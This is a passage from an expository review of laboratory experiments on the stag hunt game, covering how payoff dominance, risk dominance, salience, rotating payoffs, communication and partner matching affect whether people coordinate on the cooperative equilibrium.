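Dubois and colleagues tried to separate the two. They repeated the first of these games and added two others, also with a threshold of 0.8, that differed from each other only in scale. Increasing the scale alone did not affect how often people chose each action, but relative riskiness did. They define relative riskiness as the range of hare's payoffs divided by the range of stag's. When they lowered this ratio and kept a + b the same, people chose hare much more often.

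In the notation used here, the ratio in these games is

(T − P)/(R − S) = (R − P − a)/(R − P + b).

If two games have the same threshold and the same a + b, they also have the same a and the same b, so the ratio can fall only if R − P falls. With losses of 3 and 12, the ratio is 30/45 when R − P is 33 and 5/20 when R − P is 8. Dubois and colleagues describe their result as an effect of riskiness, but it is equally an effect of how much better it is for both players to hunt stag than for both to hunt hare.

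An experiment that Silva reanalyses makes the comparison more directly. It had 128 people, 75 rounds and two games, each with losses of 11 and 13 and a threshold of 0.54. Subtracting each game's lowest payoff from all of its payoffs gives the following.

| R, S, T, P | R − P | Stag, round 1 | Stag, round 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 0, 3, 13 | 1 | 64% | 50% |
| 84, 0, 73, 13 | 71 | 81% | 88% |

The replicator equation, the best-response rule and the logit rule all predict the same path for both games if they start from the same point. But the groups started from different points, and the gap between them grew. By the last round of the first game, everyone in one of the four sessions chose stag, almost everyone in another chose hare, and the other two sessions were split about evenly. With so few sessions, the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction matches the result of Dubois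 and colleagues.

One possible explanation is that people care slightly about their partners. With the adjusted losses from the previous section, a weight of about 1.4 per cent on the partner's payoff is enough to make stag risk-dominant in the second game, while the first game needs a weight of more than 50 per cent. A large R − P could therefore affect choices through concern for others, even if people respond only to their adjusted losses.

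Expectations are a better-supported explanation. In *To Catch a Stag*, Jagau (2024) varied payoff dominance and risk dominance independently, gave people no feedback between choices, and asked what they expected others to do. Both types of dominance affected choices. People's beliefs about others accounted for their reactions to risk dominance and most of their reactions to payoff dominance, leaving only a minor role for concern about others or for assuming that others think alike. On this account, a higher R − P makes people expect more stag hunting, which makes hunting stag a best reply.

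Silva proposes a single measure, relative salience, that combines the two influences. With the payoffs rescaled so that R = 1 and S = 0, stag's salience is e/(e + exp(P)), hare's is exp(P)/(exp(P) + exp(1 − T)), and relative salience is stag's divided by hare's. It rises with R − P when the losses stay the same. Relative salience is 1.17 in the hare-favouring example and 1.39 in the balanced example. In the pooled data, the average share of stag stayed above one half only where relative salience was above about 1.15.

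The measure predicted choices better than basin size did, and its advantage was larger in the last round than in the first. Silva compared it with the alternatives on the same pool of experiments, so a test on new games would be more convincing. In that pool, games with a larger stag basin often also have a larger R − P, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to the predictions.

### When the payoffs change every round

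People who play one game repeatedly can learn to choose the left button without learning anything about stag hunts. Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin (2000), in *Strategic similarity and emergent conventions*, prevented this by changing the payoffs and the positions of the actions across a series of similar stag hunts. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017), in *Coordination and Transfer*, report that any convention that emerged in that experiment was to choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium. They used the same 75 games with new groups of eight and got the same result.

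The deviation losses don't rule out players following the rule "choose the equilibrium that is better for both". If everyone follows it, following it is a best reply in every stag hunt, whatever the threshold. The same is true of the rule "choose the risk-dominant action". Players therefore have to coordinate on a rule, and payoff dominance may be easier to recognise when the payoffs keep changing.

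But changing payoffs alone aren't enough to produce this convention. The students who played 16 games per round also saw many different payoffs, yet they ended up choosing hare in most of the games with high thresholds. They played for 15 rounds and never met a partner twice, whereas each member of a group of eight met every other member about 11 times over 75 rounds.

Cooper and Van Huyck then gave their groups a different task, in which each of eight players chooses a number from 1 to 7 and does best by matching the number at a particular rank among the others' choices. Everyone does better if all choose a higher number. People who had first played the stag hunts chose higher numbers than people who had not. The effect was strongest in groups that had settled on stag.

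Cooperation learned in the stag hunt does not always carry over to harsher games. Two groups of eight that had learned to hunt stag then played a game in which each player's payoff depends on the lowest number anyone in the group chooses, and both groups quickly fell to the safe choice. If each person cooperates independently with probability 0.8, a single partner will cooperate 80 per cent of the time, but all seven other members of a group of eight will do so only 21 per cent of the time.

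### Choices across the T–S plane

Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2016) had 541 people at a games festival in Barcelona play games from all four quadrants of the plane, as they report in *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*. R was 10, P was 5, T ran from 5 to 15 and S from 0 to 10. Each person played 13 to 18 rounds, with a new random partner and new payoffs each round, and earned lottery tickets for shopping vouchers. In the stag hunts, a and b each ran from 1 to 4, and people chose stag 46 per cent of the time.

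Across the whole plane, the share of cooperative choices followed S − T, which equals a − b − 5 in these games. The share rose gradually with a − b, and Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues report no jump on the diagonal, where a = b. We would expect this if the losses influence people but few of them work out which action is risk-dominant. R − P was always 5, so the experiment can't show whether R − P has a separate effect.

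Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues sorted the players into five groups according to how often each cooperated in each quadrant.

| Type | Share of people | Approximate rule | Choice in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | cooperate only if S is at least T | hare |
| Pessimist | 21% | cooperate only if S is above P | hare |
| Optimist | 20% | cooperate only if R is above T | stag |
| Trustful | 17% | nearly always cooperate | stag |
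| Undefined | 12% | choose roughly at random | either |

If people followed these rules exactly, they would choose stag 43 per cent of the time in every stag hunt, which is close to the observed average. None of the rules changes at the diagonal. Pessimists make the maximin choice, and optimists pursue the highest payoff without considering whether their partner will cooperate.

This method was very unlikely to find a type that switches at the diagonal, because it used each person's average over a whole quadrant, and such a person would have averaged near one half in the stag hunts. There is also too little data to look at individuals more closely, since only 16 of the 121 games were strictly inside the stag-hunt region and a typical participant played about two of them. The aggregate pattern is good evidence against a sharp change at a = b for people in general, but the five types are weak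 evidence about how any one person responds to different stag hunts.

### Talking first

Most of the results above come from people who could not communicate, so they provide a baseline for judging the effect of promises. In the game with losses of 1 and 7, where Clark and colleagues found agreements fragile, the share of people choosing stag without communication fell from 52 per cent to zero in eight rounds. Aumann's argument that promises are uninformative applies to that game because T is greater than P.

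Guerci (2026), in *GT Behaviour*, uses a game with payoffs R = 20, S = 0 and T = P = 14. The argument is weaker in this game because T equals P. The losses are 6 and 14, so the threshold is 0.7. Guerci tests whether talk helps by comparing how often pairs coordinate in two parts of the session. Charness's results suggest that the order of speaking and deciding may matter as much as the payoffs.

### Partners, time and money

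The matching scheme can change the results even when the payoffs stay the same. Among the earlier games with a threshold of 0.8, Dal Bó and colleagues found that people chose stag more often when they could expect to meet the same partner more often. By round 8, people who met each partner at most twice chose stag 13 per cent of the time, compared with 31 to 71 per cent in the groups of eight. People who expect to meet again may hunt stag now to encourage a partner to do so later, and stag is then worth more to them than its payoff in a single round.

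For pairs who always play together, *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) simulates two agents who don't know the payoffs and learn from repeated play, and compares them with people in a recent experiment. The agents reached stag when they learned slowly and made mistakes. For the exploring Q-learners in the previous section, more noise favoured the risk-dominant equilibrium instead, so we can't predict which way a pair will go from noise alone.

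Small groups also make it hard to separate ordinary learning from the rare shifts between equilibria that determine long-run behaviour. With eight players and a threshold of 0.8, stag is a player's best reply only if at least six of the other seven hunt stag. If two players choose hare, hare becomes the best reply for everyone else, so the group can leave stag by accident within 75 rounds.

The theory assumes that payoffs include everything a player cares about, but money payoffs may not capture attitudes to risk. To test for this, Dal Bó and colleagues gave another 70 people the same 16 games but turned their points into percentage chances of winning $35. With only one prize, both cautious and adventurous players do best by maximizing their chance of winning. Choices differed significantly from those in the cash version in three games in the first round and in none by the last. Risk aversion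 therefore can't explain why people gave up stag in those games.

The lottery doesn't remove feelings about the other player. Suppose someone cares only about earning more than her partner. If both hunt the same animal, they earn the same amount. If they choose differently, the hare hunter earns more whenever T is above S, so hare is at least as good as stag against either choice. She therefore has no reason to prefer stag, even if she expects her partner to hunt it. In Barcelona, the largest group of players behaved roughly this way.
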